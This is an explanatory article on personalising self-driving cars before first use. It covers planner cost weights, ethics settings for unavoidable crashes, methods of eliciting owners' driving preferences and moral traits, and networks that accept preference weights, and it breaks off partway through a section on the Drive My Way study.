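# Configuring a self-driving car to its owner's preferences and moral traits before first use

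## What can be set before the first drive

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. The software must handle many choices on which sensible drivers differ, such as how hard to brake, how much room to leave a cyclist, and whether to overtake a slow lorry or stay behind it. Engineers at the manufacturer have usually made these choices once, for every buyer. Configuring a car to its owner means setting some of them according to the owner's wishes before the owner first travels in it. Most of these choices are mundane, but philosophers have extended the idea to what the car should do when every available manoeuvre will hurt somebody.

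### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car repeats the same cycle several times a second. Its software uses measurements from cameras, and on many cars from radar or laser scanners, to work out where the lanes, vehicles and people are. It then forecasts where those vehicles and people will be over the next few seconds. A part of the software called the planner compares possible manoeuvres and chooses one, which sets the car's next path and speed. The car carries out the start of that manoeuvre, then repeats the cycle with new measurements.

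The planner ranks the candidates with an objective, a formula that scores each one, either as a cost to minimise or as a reward to maximise. In the research system described in *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), two planning programs, one hand-written and one trained on driving data, each propose a path. The hand-written program simulates fifteen options and proposes the best. It tries five speeds, from a fifth of the speed limit up to the limit, each at the lane's centre and a metre to either side. The system assumes that other vehicles will keep their speed and direction, and it rejects any proposal that would put the car at fault in a collision within two seconds. It scores the remaining proposals mainly on comfort, progress and time to collision, with weights of 2, 5 and 7 respectively. If it rejects both proposals, the car brakes hard in a straight line.

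Numbers like the 2, 5 and 7 are preference weights, which set how much each aim counts in the objective. They are the most obvious settings to adjust to an owner's wishes.

### An owner's wish in a lane change

Take a car travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) behind a lorry doing 20. The lorry is 30 metres ahead, so the car closes the gap at 5 metres a second and would reach it in six seconds. The next lane is free apart from a car some way back. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic*, give an objective for this kind of manoeuvre:

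total cost = (safety weight × safety cost) + (comfort weight × comfort cost) + (efficiency weight × efficiency cost)

The safety cost accumulates whenever the time to collision between the car and a vehicle ahead or behind is below a threshold. The lorry counts only until the car has left its lane. The comfort cost is the sum of the squares of the car's forward and sideways accelerations, so a single sharp swerve raises it more than several gentle movements. The efficiency cost is the distance the car loses by dropping below its initial speed.

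The minimum sideways discomfort of a lane change is inversely proportional to the cube of its duration, so the minimum for a six-second change is an eighth of that for a three-second one. But at a steady speed, the car would draw level with the lorry's bumper just as it finished a six-second change. The planner can either change lanes faster, which is less comfortable, or slow down first, which takes longer. An owner who gets carsick would want a larger comfort weight, which favours gentle braking and a slow lane change, while an owner in a hurry would want a larger efficiency weight.

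Only the ratios between the weights affect how the car ranks manoeuvres, so doubling all three doesn't change the ranking. Raising the efficiency weight alone has the same effect as lowering the other two, including safety. An owner who sets the car to drive faster therefore also makes it less cautious, unless something else in the design prevents this.

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) tested such adjustments in a simulated merge into a neighbouring lane. A language model turned a passenger's remark into weights on a scale of one to ten and a target speed. "I'm feeling dizzy" produced a weight of 7 for gentle acceleration and a target of 10 metres a second; for a passenger running "super late", the figures were 3 and 15. The car's behaviour changed much less than these settings did, because the surrounding traffic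 limited its speed. It averaged 3.33 metres a second for the dizzy passenger and 3.53 for the late one, and the merge took 10.2 and 10.0 seconds respectively. According to the paper, comfort requests led to lower acceleration and steering rates. In its measurements, however, both were slightly higher after "I'm feeling dizzy" than after the follow-up request to drive normally, even though the first remark produced a larger weight on comfort.

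The user cannot change one term in the same objective, a very large penalty on any path whose collision probability exceeds a threshold. The penalty is meant as a safety floor, a limit that no owner's setting may cross, but it did not always work. In another simulated merge, Martinez-Baselga and colleagues used weights that the language model had derived from a description with the words "no immediate collision risk is present", and the car crashed. Mosaic applies its limit before it scores the paths, so no choice of weights can bring back a rejected path. In simulated tests, Mosaic's shared check and harder emergency braking cut at-fault collisions to 16, from 25 with either planning program alone.

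### Comfort, risk and the unavoidable crash

Comfort and pace settings cover acceleration, cornering, cruising speed and how readily the car changes lanes. They mostly affect the people in the car. Manufacturers already offer these settings as driving profiles, named presets such as "cautious" or "assertive".

Risk in ordinary traffic is harder to see. Every drive carries a small chance of a collision, and the planner's choices shift that chance between people. A car that moves towards the oncoming lane to give a cyclist an extra half metre makes the cyclist safer and its own passengers slightly less safe. The cyclist is a third party, meaning anyone outside the car whom it can harm. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that separately computes the risk from the perspectives of the car and of other road users, and balances both against travel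 efficiency. When an objective has separate terms for these risks, someone has to choose their weights, and the owner could be the one to do it.

An ethics setting is a rule or weight, fixed in advance, that determines how much each person's safety counts in an unavoidable crash, when every possible manoeuvre would hurt someone. The usual examples are thought experiments such as the tunnel problem, in which the car must hit either a child in the road or the tunnel wall. Unlike a driving profile, which an owner can judge after a week of commuting, an ethics setting may never operate in the car's lifetime. If it does, an owner who regrets the choice will learn of the mistake only after the crash.

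The kinds of setting also require different facts about the owner. A preference is what somebody wants from a ride. It may last, or it may change between morning and evening. *Drive My Way* (2026), a study of a driving model that adapts to individuals, separates long-term preferences from short-term instructions, such as to drive aggressively, but both concern the manner of driving. A moral trait is a lasting tendency in how a person judges between people, such as how strongly they favour themselves over strangers.

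The Conversation's 2014 article *Self-driving cars need ‘adjustable ethics’ set by owners* lists options that the philosopher Patrick Lin raised. An owner might set the car to value everyone equally, give some people such as children precedence, protect the owner's life above all, or minimize property damage or legal liability. The first three look like moral traits turned into settings. Minimizing damage or liability is closer to a preference, though other people may bear the consequences.

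A person's preferences can also conflict with their moral judgements. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes 2016 research by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which people tended to agree that everyone would be better off if cars minimised casualties, but had a personal incentive to ride in cars that would protect them at all costs. A setting based on what such a person thinks is right would therefore differ from one based on which car they would buy.

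### Personal, mandatory or no ethics setting

The philosopher Bracanović sorts proposals for how a self-driving car should act in a crash largely by who chooses its ethics setting. The owner or passenger chooses a personal ethics setting, while the state requires the same mandatory ethics setting for all cars. A car with no ethics setting has no rule for choosing one human life over another.

In one of his cases, a car can save its two passengers only by sacrificing one pedestrian. A self-protective personal setting and a casualty-minimising mandatory setting would both save the passengers. In another, the car can save three pedestrians only by sacrificing its one passenger. Here the personal setting would save the passenger, while the mandatory setting would save the pedestrians. A car with no ethics setting would not compare the lives at stake in either case. It might behave like Mosaic's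 emergency stop, which brakes in a straight line whoever is in front.

Bracanović's contrast explicitly assumes that "personal" settings would be predominantly selfish, though not by definition, and that the mandatory setting would be impartial, for example by always saving the greatest number. But an altruistic owner could choose the rule that minimises casualties, and a legislature could in principle require cars to put their passengers first. Arguments against "personal" settings are therefore often objections to selfish settings rather than to letting owners choose.

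In *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, Formosa (2022) argues for a middle option between a mandatory setting and an "ethical knob" that the user controls. The state or another authority would mandate default settings, and users would have limited room to depart from them.

### Who is driving

An ethics setting matters only if the software is in charge at the moment of a crash, and in most cars available to private buyers, a person is in charge then.

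The scale maintained by the standards body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the software steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human must watch the road constantly. According to PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), you are driving whenever such a support feature is on, even with your feet off the pedals, but from Level 3 upwards you are not driving while the feature is on, even if you sit in the driver's seat. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) describes a Level 3 car as one that drives itself in limited conditions and whose human must take over when it issues a request. At Level 4 the human can ignore such a request, and a Level 5 car never makes one.

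The level of automation determines whether the owner's settings configure a system that assists the driver or one that does the driving. The owner of a Level 2 car is still the driver and should already be braking or steering in an emergency, so a software rule about whom to protect would conflict with the driver's own actions. At Levels 3 to 5, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) makes crash avoidance part of the automated system's job, so a choice the owner made months earlier could be the last human decision before the impact.

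In late 2026 the market for private cars has, if anything, moved back towards Level 2. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system in Germany in May 2022, at first only for dense traffic at up to 60 km/h. It left the system out of the updated S-Class because demand was lukewarm and production costs were high, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* (in Czech). BMW has also dropped Level 3 from the updated 7 Series because of low demand, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). Both companies are still developing the technology.

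Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system despite its name. In both the United States and China, the driver must stay attentive and is fully responsible, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it’s still hands-on* (2026). The release notes for version 15, which appear in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), mention speed profiles that the driver can raise, for instance to cancel the car's slowing for a speed camera. These profiles affect the car's speed but not whom it protects in a crash.

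Unsupervised driving in customers' Teslas may begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). It would be limited to a network that Tesla manages, in zones where the company's robotaxis already operate. If an owner's car carries strangers in such a network, the owner, the passenger and the fleet operator would each have some claim to choose its settings.

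### Four moments of choice

A setting can be fixed at the factory, at purchase, at first use or before each trip. Most are now chosen at the factory. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues note that engineers typically tune the weights by trial and leave them fixed once the car is on the road. A mandatory ethics setting would also belong at the factory, since no owner could alter it.

The buyer chooses a self-driving system at purchase. Tesla says three of every four of its North American buyers opt for Full Self-Driving then, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026). A buyer who also had to specify how an unsupervised car should behave would usually be guessing. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people, found that only 5% of American adults had ever ridden in one by February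 2026. Of those who had, four in ten would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 5% of those who had not. Some of that gap must come from people who were already keen trying the cars first, but it is wide enough to suggest that answers given before any experience may change.

At first use, the car is parked with the owner in the seat, so the conversation can be longer. The language-model system that Martinez-Baselga and colleagues built would suit this setting because it describes the planned change in ordinary words and applies the new weights only after the user confirms. The same exchange could take place before each trip, when the owner can naturally mention wishes that depend on the day, for example because they are late or feel sick. If moral traits really are lasting, the car doesn't need to ask about them again every morning, although a parent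 might well want a different ethics setting with a child in the back.

Configuration before the first drive differs from learning after deployment, in which the car changes its behaviour based on data gathered while the owner uses it. For example, if a Tesla driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same speed camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows there.

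## Finding out what the owner wants

A planner needs numerical preference weights, but few people could say offhand how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid a hard brake. Designers therefore have to infer the weights from tasks a person can do before the car first drives them: filling in a questionnaire, comparing recorded drives, driving a simulator or judging moral dilemmas.

### Questionnaires

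The simplest method is to ask the owner. *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, from Florida Atlantic University, describes a study in which participants answered 46 questions about how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to behave. Most preferred a less aggressive version of their own driving, while those who trusted the technology expected the car to behave much as they did. Questions can also cover conditions the owner has not yet experienced in a self-driving car. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023) used written scenarios to study speed preferences, with a Level 3 car driving a character on various roads and in various weather and traffic.

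A designer still has to turn the owner's ratings into settings, such as a following distance for somebody who calls their driving "sporty". People also judge their driving imperfectly. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) asked 42 Mercedes-Benz employees to rate their style from calm to sporty, then measured their speeds and following gaps on a German motorway. The ratings agreed only moderately with the measurements, with a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The same people rated themselves as sportier when asked to imagine how a passenger would rate them (2.90 out of 5, against 2.62). This complicates a questionnaire for self-driving cars, because owners answer as drivers but will travel as passengers.

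### Choosing between two drives

A buyer who can't quantify how much they dislike hard braking may still know which of two drives they prefer. In a pairwise procedure, the buyer watches two recorded or simulated drives, usually through the same situation, and picks one. The software estimates the buyer's preference weights from a series of these choices.

The usual assumption is that people score each drive with a weighted sum, much like a planner's objective, and tend to pick the higher score but sometimes slip. The probability of a choice is then the logistic function of the difference in scores:

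probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two drives' scores to calculate the probability that a buyer prefers one to the other. Suppose that, for one buyer, each second of delay lowers a drive's score by 0.05 and each hard brake lowers it by 2. Drive A is 20 seconds slower than drive B, so it scores −1. Drive B brakes hard once and scores −2. The difference is 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 that the buyer prefers A. If the two drives had equal scores, the probability would be 0.5.

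In practice, the software has to infer the weights from the buyer's choice. Suppose the buyer's penalty for a hard brake is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5. The probability of choosing A is 0.73 if the penalty is 2 and 0.38 if it is 0.5. If the buyer chooses A, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the penalty is 2 from 0.50 to about 0.66, since 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.38) is about 0.66. Real systems do the same with thousands of candidate sets of weights.

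Doubling every weight leaves a planner's ranking of manoeuvres unchanged, but in this model it raises the probability of choosing A from 0.73 to 0.88. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently the person chooses.

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses the model, combining it with Bayesian updating. Instead of asking passengers which of two drives they prefer, it assumes they prefer the one with the higher average emotion score. This spares passengers from recalling and comparing whole trips, although the passengers in the experiments were simulated.

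Pairwise choices can mislead. The order or position of the options may sway people, so *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), which includes a survey on self-driving cars, used neutral labels and avoided words such as "first" and "left". Participants also had to report their confidence and their reasons. A harder problem is that the score contains only the features its designer thought to include. If a buyer rejects drive B because it passed too close to a cyclist, and the score has no term for cyclists, the software will attribute the choice to something else, such as braking. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) proposes asking about features as well as the preferred drive. The answers can show which of two listed features mattered, but they can't reveal a missing one unless buyers may answer in their own words.

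### Picking the next question

The answer to a two-way choice carries at most one bit of information, so a buyer might have to compare very many pairs unless the software selects them well. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had software use the earlier answers to generate each new pair. It chose the pair whose answer should rule out the largest volume of the space of possible weights. In a driving simulation, this method approached the right weights faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively.

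Two years later, *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), also co-written by Sadigh, proved that a pair of identical drives gets the best possible score under this rule, even though comparing them would reveal nothing. The method had worked because the search usually settled on some other pair. Even then, people could often barely tell the two drives apart, as if they had been asked whether a robot should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres a second.

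Their replacement maximises information gain, which is the software's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known. The best question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the software can't predict. In the braking example, the choice between A and B gains only about 0.09 bits, because either type of buyer might plausibly choose either drive. A better question would compare a drive that is 100 seconds slower with one that has four hard brakes. A buyer whose penalty for a hard brake is 2 would choose the slower drive with probability 0.95, and a buyer whose penalty is 0.5 would choose it with probability 0.05. That question gains about 0.72 bits, eight times as much. The 2017 rule would rate it no higher than a choice between two copies of the same drive.

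In simulations, including one of driving, fifteen people answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier and preferred the behaviour that resulted from them. Bıyık and colleagues also worked out that questioning should stop once even the best remaining question isn't informative enough to justify the burden of asking it, such as the time it takes the person to answer. In simulated tests, an "About Equal" button reduced the number of wrong answers. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compared choices that included such a button with a sliding scale. Users found the choices slightly but consistently easier, and there was no significant difference in how well the two approaches learned.

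### Learning from the owner's own driving

A simulator session can replace questions. The buyer drives, and the software looks for weights that would explain the driving. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning because it infers an objective from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that scores well on a given objective. For example, if each second of delay carries a penalty of 0.05 and a driver regularly gives up 20 seconds to avoid one hard brake, then that driver's penalty for a hard brake must be more than 1.

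Newer methods can copy a driving style more closely. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) compared five ways of learning individual driving styles. Inverse reinforcement learning had the lowest style-similarity score, 0.659, compared with 0.680 for learning from preferences and 0.706 for the paper's own method. The differences are small, and a close match is useful only if the driver wants the car to drive as they do.

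### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues tested that assumption with 15 students. Each drove a 9.6-mile simulated route and, in a later session, rode as a passenger through parts of it in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that nobody would recognise their own drive by its quirks.

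On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Depending on the driving task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% had misidentified it. The correlation between preferred and perceived style was 0.86, but only 0.40 between perceived and actual style. One participant complained about their own drive, saying that the car had left more room than they would have.

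The result varied across students and tasks. Six of the 15 students preferred their own style in every task. The difference between the style students chose and their own driving was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one of the others the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. The simulator also didn't move, so the students couldn't feel the braking.

Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, reached a similar result in a car cabin mounted on a moving platform. Fourteen people drove a motorway route themselves, then rode in automated mode and adjusted the car's behaviour on a screen. With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly, accelerated more smoothly, left longer following gaps and stayed closer to the centre of the lane than they had. Some of these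 differences may come from the software. Lane position was not among the listed settings, so the more central driving is weak evidence that participants wanted it. The lower speeds and longer gaps are better evidence, because participants could adjust both.

Vasile and colleagues found no such shift on a real motorway. Their 42 participants first drove normally, then drove back the way they would want a Level 3 car to drive. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), they averaged 0.38 on the way out and 0.36 on the way back. The difference was not significant. The participants later rode in a defensive car, with a safety driver at the wheel. Those whose own driving was similar to the car's found it more comfortable than the more aggressive drivers did.

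Both methods could be accurate and still give different results. People who demonstrate their ideal style at the wheel may fall back on habit, and they have full control of the car. After riding as passengers, 26 of the 42 named the defensive car's style as the one they wanted, or as one of several. But 23 already drove in a similar way, so few of them may have changed their minds. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) also describes the earlier research as split, with two studies favouring the driver's own style and two favouring a more defensive one. For a first setting, the experiments support starting with the owner's driving style, making it somewhat more cautious, and then letting the owner compare the result with alternatives as a passenger.

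### Adjusting a copied style

Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, built a system that adapts a car's driving to a person's style. It observes how the person drives and summarises their style in three numbers, called a user embedding. From the embedding and the surrounding traffic, a neural network predicts the person's preferred speed and following distance, and when they would change lanes. Conventional controllers then carry out the manoeuvres and keep the following distance safe.

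To make aggressiveness adjustable, the researchers trained part of the network to predict each driver's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving, using only the driver's embedding. This gave them a direction along which the predicted score rises. Shifting a person's embedding forward or backward along it makes the car drive more aggressively or more cautiously than that person. Some other habits, such as the share of time spent in the left lane, did not vary significantly along this direction.

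Thirty people drove a motion simulator for ten minutes each to supply the training data. Another 24 drove, then rode in several versions of the car, including a copy of their own style and versions shifted by 15 points either way on the questionnaire's scale of 11 to 55. The copy matched their speed with 93.6% accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81%. Participants rated the shifted versions as more and less aggressive, as intended. More than a fifth preferred the aggressive version and more than a quarter the cautious one. However, an owner may want a setting that breaks the law. The drivers were told to assume a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, but average speeds at the aggressive end reached 78.6.

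The study also looked for traits that predicted these preferences. More conscientious participants tended to rate the cautious version as more competent compared with the copy (a correlation of 0.71). People who were more open to new experiences tended to be more comfortable with the aggressive version, and self-described fast drivers rated it as more intelligent and trustworthy than the copy.

Schrum and colleagues conclude that conscientious people may want a more cautious car than their own driving would suggest, but the conscientious participants may simply have disliked the version that copied their driving. The more conscientious participants were, the more comfortable they tended to find the cautious version compared with the copy (a correlation of 0.46), and the correlation for the aggressive version was almost the same (0.45). With 24 participants and many pairs of variables, some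 of the correlations could also be due to chance, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

The University of Michigan's *What humans want in an automated vehicle* reports that riders felt least safe when they scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability but the car's own "personality" scored lower on those traits. Openness made no difference in this study. Conscientiousness matters in both studies, but neither gives a rule for turning a personality score into a following distance.

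### Measuring moral traits

An ethics setting requires different evidence, because a test ride can't include a fatal crash. The most direct method is to have people rank moral considerations. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots in places such as shopping centres. Each user has an "ethical profile" that ranks from 1 to 5 how much precedence to give, for example, elderly people or people with a small child. Such a form is quick to fill in, but it doesn't show what the user would give up when two highly ranked considerations conflict.

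Dilemmas force the owner to make that choice. The best-known collection is the Moral Machine, a website that had gathered over 30 million answers by October 2017. A typical session has 13 scenarios in which a self-driving car must either stay on course or swerve, and somebody dies either way. In one, the brakes have failed, and the car will kill either three elderly pedestrians crossing against the signal or its three passengers, one of them a child.

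Thirteen answers provide little data for estimating how much a person values age, number, legality and everything else that varies between scenarios. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the values of individuals and their group together. The model converts the characters on each side into 18 features, such as being old or a doctor. Each respondent has a moral weight for each feature, and the value of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features. The probability of swerving is the logistic function of the difference between the two outcomes' values, as in the choice between drives.

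The model uses information about the group to fill in what an individual's answers leave open. It treats each person's weights as scattered around a group average, and it estimates that average, the spread around it and which weights tend to go together. Someone who cares a lot about babies probably also cares about pregnant women, so an answer about babies helps estimate the weight on pregnant women too. As a simplified example, suppose that the group's average weight on saving a child is 1, with a variance of 0.25 between people, and that one owner's few answers alone suggest a weight of 3, with a variance of 1. If each figure counts in inverse proportion to its variance, the combined estimate is (4 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 1.4. If more answers reduced the owner's variance to 0.1, the estimate would rise to about 2.4.

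Kim and colleagues fitted the model to each respondent's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. Its accuracy rose as the group grew from 4 to 128 people. A version that made its estimates for each respondent without using other people's answers did not improve. Respondents took longer on the dilemmas where the model was least certain of their choice, which suggests that its uncertainty reflects real difficulty in choosing.

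Borrowing from the group shortens the session and works well for an owner with ordinary views. An owner with unusual views, who has the most to gain from a personal ethics setting, gets one closer to everyone else's until they have answered many more questions. The dilemmas also present the passengers as characters in a story, so the answers can show how strongly an owner favours passengers over pedestrians, but that may differ from how strongly they favour themselves.

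### Predicting morals from a profile

A manufacturer probably can't replace the dilemmas by inferring an owner's moral traits from age, politics or religion. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compared such groups among the Moral Machine's human respondents on nine preferences, such as sparing the young or sparing the larger number. It scored each preference from −1 to 1 by how much the relevant feature raises or lowers the chance that respondents save someone. The groups differed little, and no preference reversed in any group. Age and gender made the most difference, and political views made very little.

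Knowing an owner's demographics therefore adds little beyond the population average. Owners in the same group can still differ widely, even if the groups' averages are close. In the 2018 model, giving each respondent their own weights improved the predictions, which would not have happened if everyone in a group thought alike.

The 2025 study also tested language models on 10,000 scenarios after giving them personas, for instance by instructing a model to answer as a conservative person. The personas changed the models' choices much more than the corresponding traits changed those of humans. With GPT-4o, the conservative persona favoured people of high social status, and the progressive persona favoured people of low status. The other two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were even more erratic. All three are old, and newer models might do better. But a manufacturer that had used any of them to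 fill in ethics settings from customer profiles would have exaggerated how much its customers' politics affect their moral choices.

### How stable the answers are

All these methods treat an answer as evidence of a lasting preference. Asking the same question twice helps to check this, but a buyer's answer can change even if their preferences haven't. In the pairwise model, a buyer who has a 0.73 probability of choosing drive A will give the same answer both times in only 61% of cases, even if their weights never change. For the easier pair, where the probability is 0.95, the answers will match in 91% of cases. A configuration session should therefore repeat its easy questions, because a reversal on those is better evidence that the buyer's preferences have changed or that they have stopped paying attention.

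Preferences also vary with the situation. In the study by Basu and colleagues, the driving task significantly affected how much participants' preferred style differed from their own. An owner may reasonably want the car to be timid at junctions and brisk on the motorway, but a questionnaire that allows only one overall style will record a compromise that fits neither.

Research by Bonnefon and colleagues suggested that people's moral answers can depend on whether they are asked about the best rule for everyone or about the car they would ride in. The format of the question may also matter. *Willingness to take responsibility* presented crash dilemmas in text and on video, and asked participants whether they would take over from the car. When the car was about to sacrifice its driver, their decision was clearly linked to their stated view on whether cars should put the driver first in the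 text version (p = 0.003), but the link fell just short of significance on video (p = 0.063). The difference is too small to prove that the format changed anything, but it is a reason not to rely on text alone.

What people say beforehand may also be a poor guide to what they do in the car. In *Want a Ride?*, Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024) recorded 12 people's attitudes to automated driving, then observed them in an automated car while they were busy with other tasks. Their attitudes predicted neither how often they intervened in the driving nor where they looked. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even so, a buyer who reports complete trust in the technology should probably get a cautious first ride.

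## Turning preferences into a driving style

A configuration session gives the manufacturer a record of what the buyer wants, such as a set of preference weights, a user embedding or just the word "cautious". If the car's planner scores a list of candidate manoeuvres, engineers can use the weights directly in its objective. In many newer systems, a neural network turns camera images into a path and a speed without scoring such a list, so engineers need another way to make it follow the owner's preferences.

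### How new weights change the manoeuvre

Like the lane-change objective, the driving model's reward in *Drive My Way* is a weighted sum. It combines scores for safety, efficiency and comfort. The safety score is 1 if the time to collision is at or above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The comfort score is 1 if steering and acceleration both stay within limits, and 0 otherwise. The efficiency score is 1 at the preferred speed and falls towards 0 as the car goes faster or slower.

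Suppose a car is behind a slow tractor and can either overtake now or wait. Overtaking would bring the car close to its preferred speed, but it would require hard acceleration and cut the time to collision with an oncoming car to 1.5 seconds. With a safety threshold of 2 seconds, overtaking might score 0 for safety, 0.9 for efficiency and 0 for comfort, while waiting scores 1, 0.3 and 1. One version of *Drive My Way* uses fixed weights of 0.35 for safety, 0.35 for efficiency and 0.30 for comfort, which give waiting a total of 0.755 and overtaking 0.315. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, overtaking scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.44. If the weights add up to 1, overtaking scores higher whenever the efficiency weight is above 0.625.

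If the threshold drops to 1 second, overtaking gets the full safety score and scores higher overall, 0.705 to 0.685, even with much milder weights of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. A setting that lowers the threshold can therefore make the car less cautious without changing the safety weight.

A planner can apply new objective weights in its next cycle. Reinforcement learning uses the objective only during training, when a network tries actions in a simulator and the high-scoring ones become more likely. An owner with different weights would therefore need a newly trained network, unless the network takes the weights as an input.

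### One network for every set of weights

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) built such a network in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*. The network is a policy, a trained program that maps what the car senses to what the car does. Ten times a second, it receives a camera view, the car's speed and acceleration, its last three actions, the speed limit and the next point on the route, and outputs a steering adjustment and a throttle or brake command.

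The policy also receives four preference weights, for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. At the start of each training drive, the software picks random weights that add up to 1. The policy receives a separate reward for each aim. The aggressiveness reward grows with acceleration and fast turning, and the comfort reward shrinks with abrupt changes in steering or speed. The speed reward is highest at a target based on the speed limit, so the policy gains nothing by breaking the limit, even for an owner who cares only about speed. The efficiency reward favors moderate speed with little throttle.

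A fifth reward, for the core driving task, has no preference weight. It penalises collisions, leaving the road, crossing into other lanes and speeding, and favours progress along the route and braking for hazards.

During training, a second network, called the critic, predicts how much of each of the five rewards an action will eventually bring. Because these predictions are separate, the software can replay a recorded drive with different preference weights, so it can learn different lessons from the same hard stop for an owner who wants comfort and an owner in a hurry. Training also penalises the critic when its predictions point in a different direction from the weights. The policy trains on so many combinations of weights that a new owner can supply their own without retraining.

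To measure each weight's effect, Surmann and his co-authors ran 480 simulated drives, raising one weight in steps from 0 to 1 while drawing the others at random. Average speed rose with the speed weight and fell with the comfort weight. Acceleration rose with aggressiveness and fell slightly with efficiency. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose with aggressiveness and fell with comfort. All these differences between a weight of 0 and a weight of 1 were statistically significant (p < 0.001). On a right turn at a T-junction, peak sideways acceleration was 4.2 metres per second squared with all the weight on aggressiveness and about 0.9 with all of it on comfort. Because the weights add up to 1, raising one to its maximum reduces the other three to 0, so each effect partly reflects their removal.

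The policy was responsive, but it drove badly. Surmann and colleagues trained ten copies and tested them in seven scenarios, where they completed an average of 57% of the route. The driving score, which is route completion reduced for collisions and other infractions, averaged 42 out of 100. All the driving took place in CARLA, a widely used simulator, and the policy ignored traffic lights. It also used simplified camera images in which every pixel was labelled as, for example, "road" or "vehicle". With ordinary colour images, the driving score was 23. The experiment is good evidence that one network can respond to many sets of weights, but it doesn't show whether a competent driving system could do so without driving worse.

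### Styles from labelled recordings

An owner may prefer to pick a style by name, and a network can learn named styles from recordings of people driving. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) labelled nearly 30,000 recorded scenes from the United States and Singapore as aggressive, normal or conservative. The labels were based on rules about speed, acceleration and gaps, adjusted to the type of road, and on a vision-language model's answers to questions about the video, such as whether the car was merging assertively. A scene was labelled aggressive if either the rules or the model classed it that way, but conservative only if both agreed. The rest were labelled normal, apart from borderline cases, which people reviewed. About 32% of lane changes were labelled aggressive, compared with 11% of scenes in which the car only followed its lane.

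The researchers then gave four existing driving models the style label as an extra input. In the best model, the label reduced the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's by about 14%.

The labels describe scenes rather than people, so the same driver can be aggressive at one junction and normal at the next. Hao and colleagues leave open how to infer a style from a user's long-term profile, which a manufacturer would need to do before the first drive. They also found that labels with more than three levels tended to overlap. Other systems offer finer control. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labels with a number that the user sets on a continuous scale. *StyleVLA* (2026) covers five styles, including sporty and comfortable, but its best result was 0.55 on a score that combines success, physical feasibility and adherence to the requested style.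 In all three systems, someone still has to decide which style suits the buyer.

### From a questionnaire to a user embedding

*Drive My Way* makes that decision from a questionnaire. Thirty people answered questions about their background, their driving history and their usual reasons for driving, such as commuting. Each then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They had to overtake, merge, cross junctions and react to hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car.

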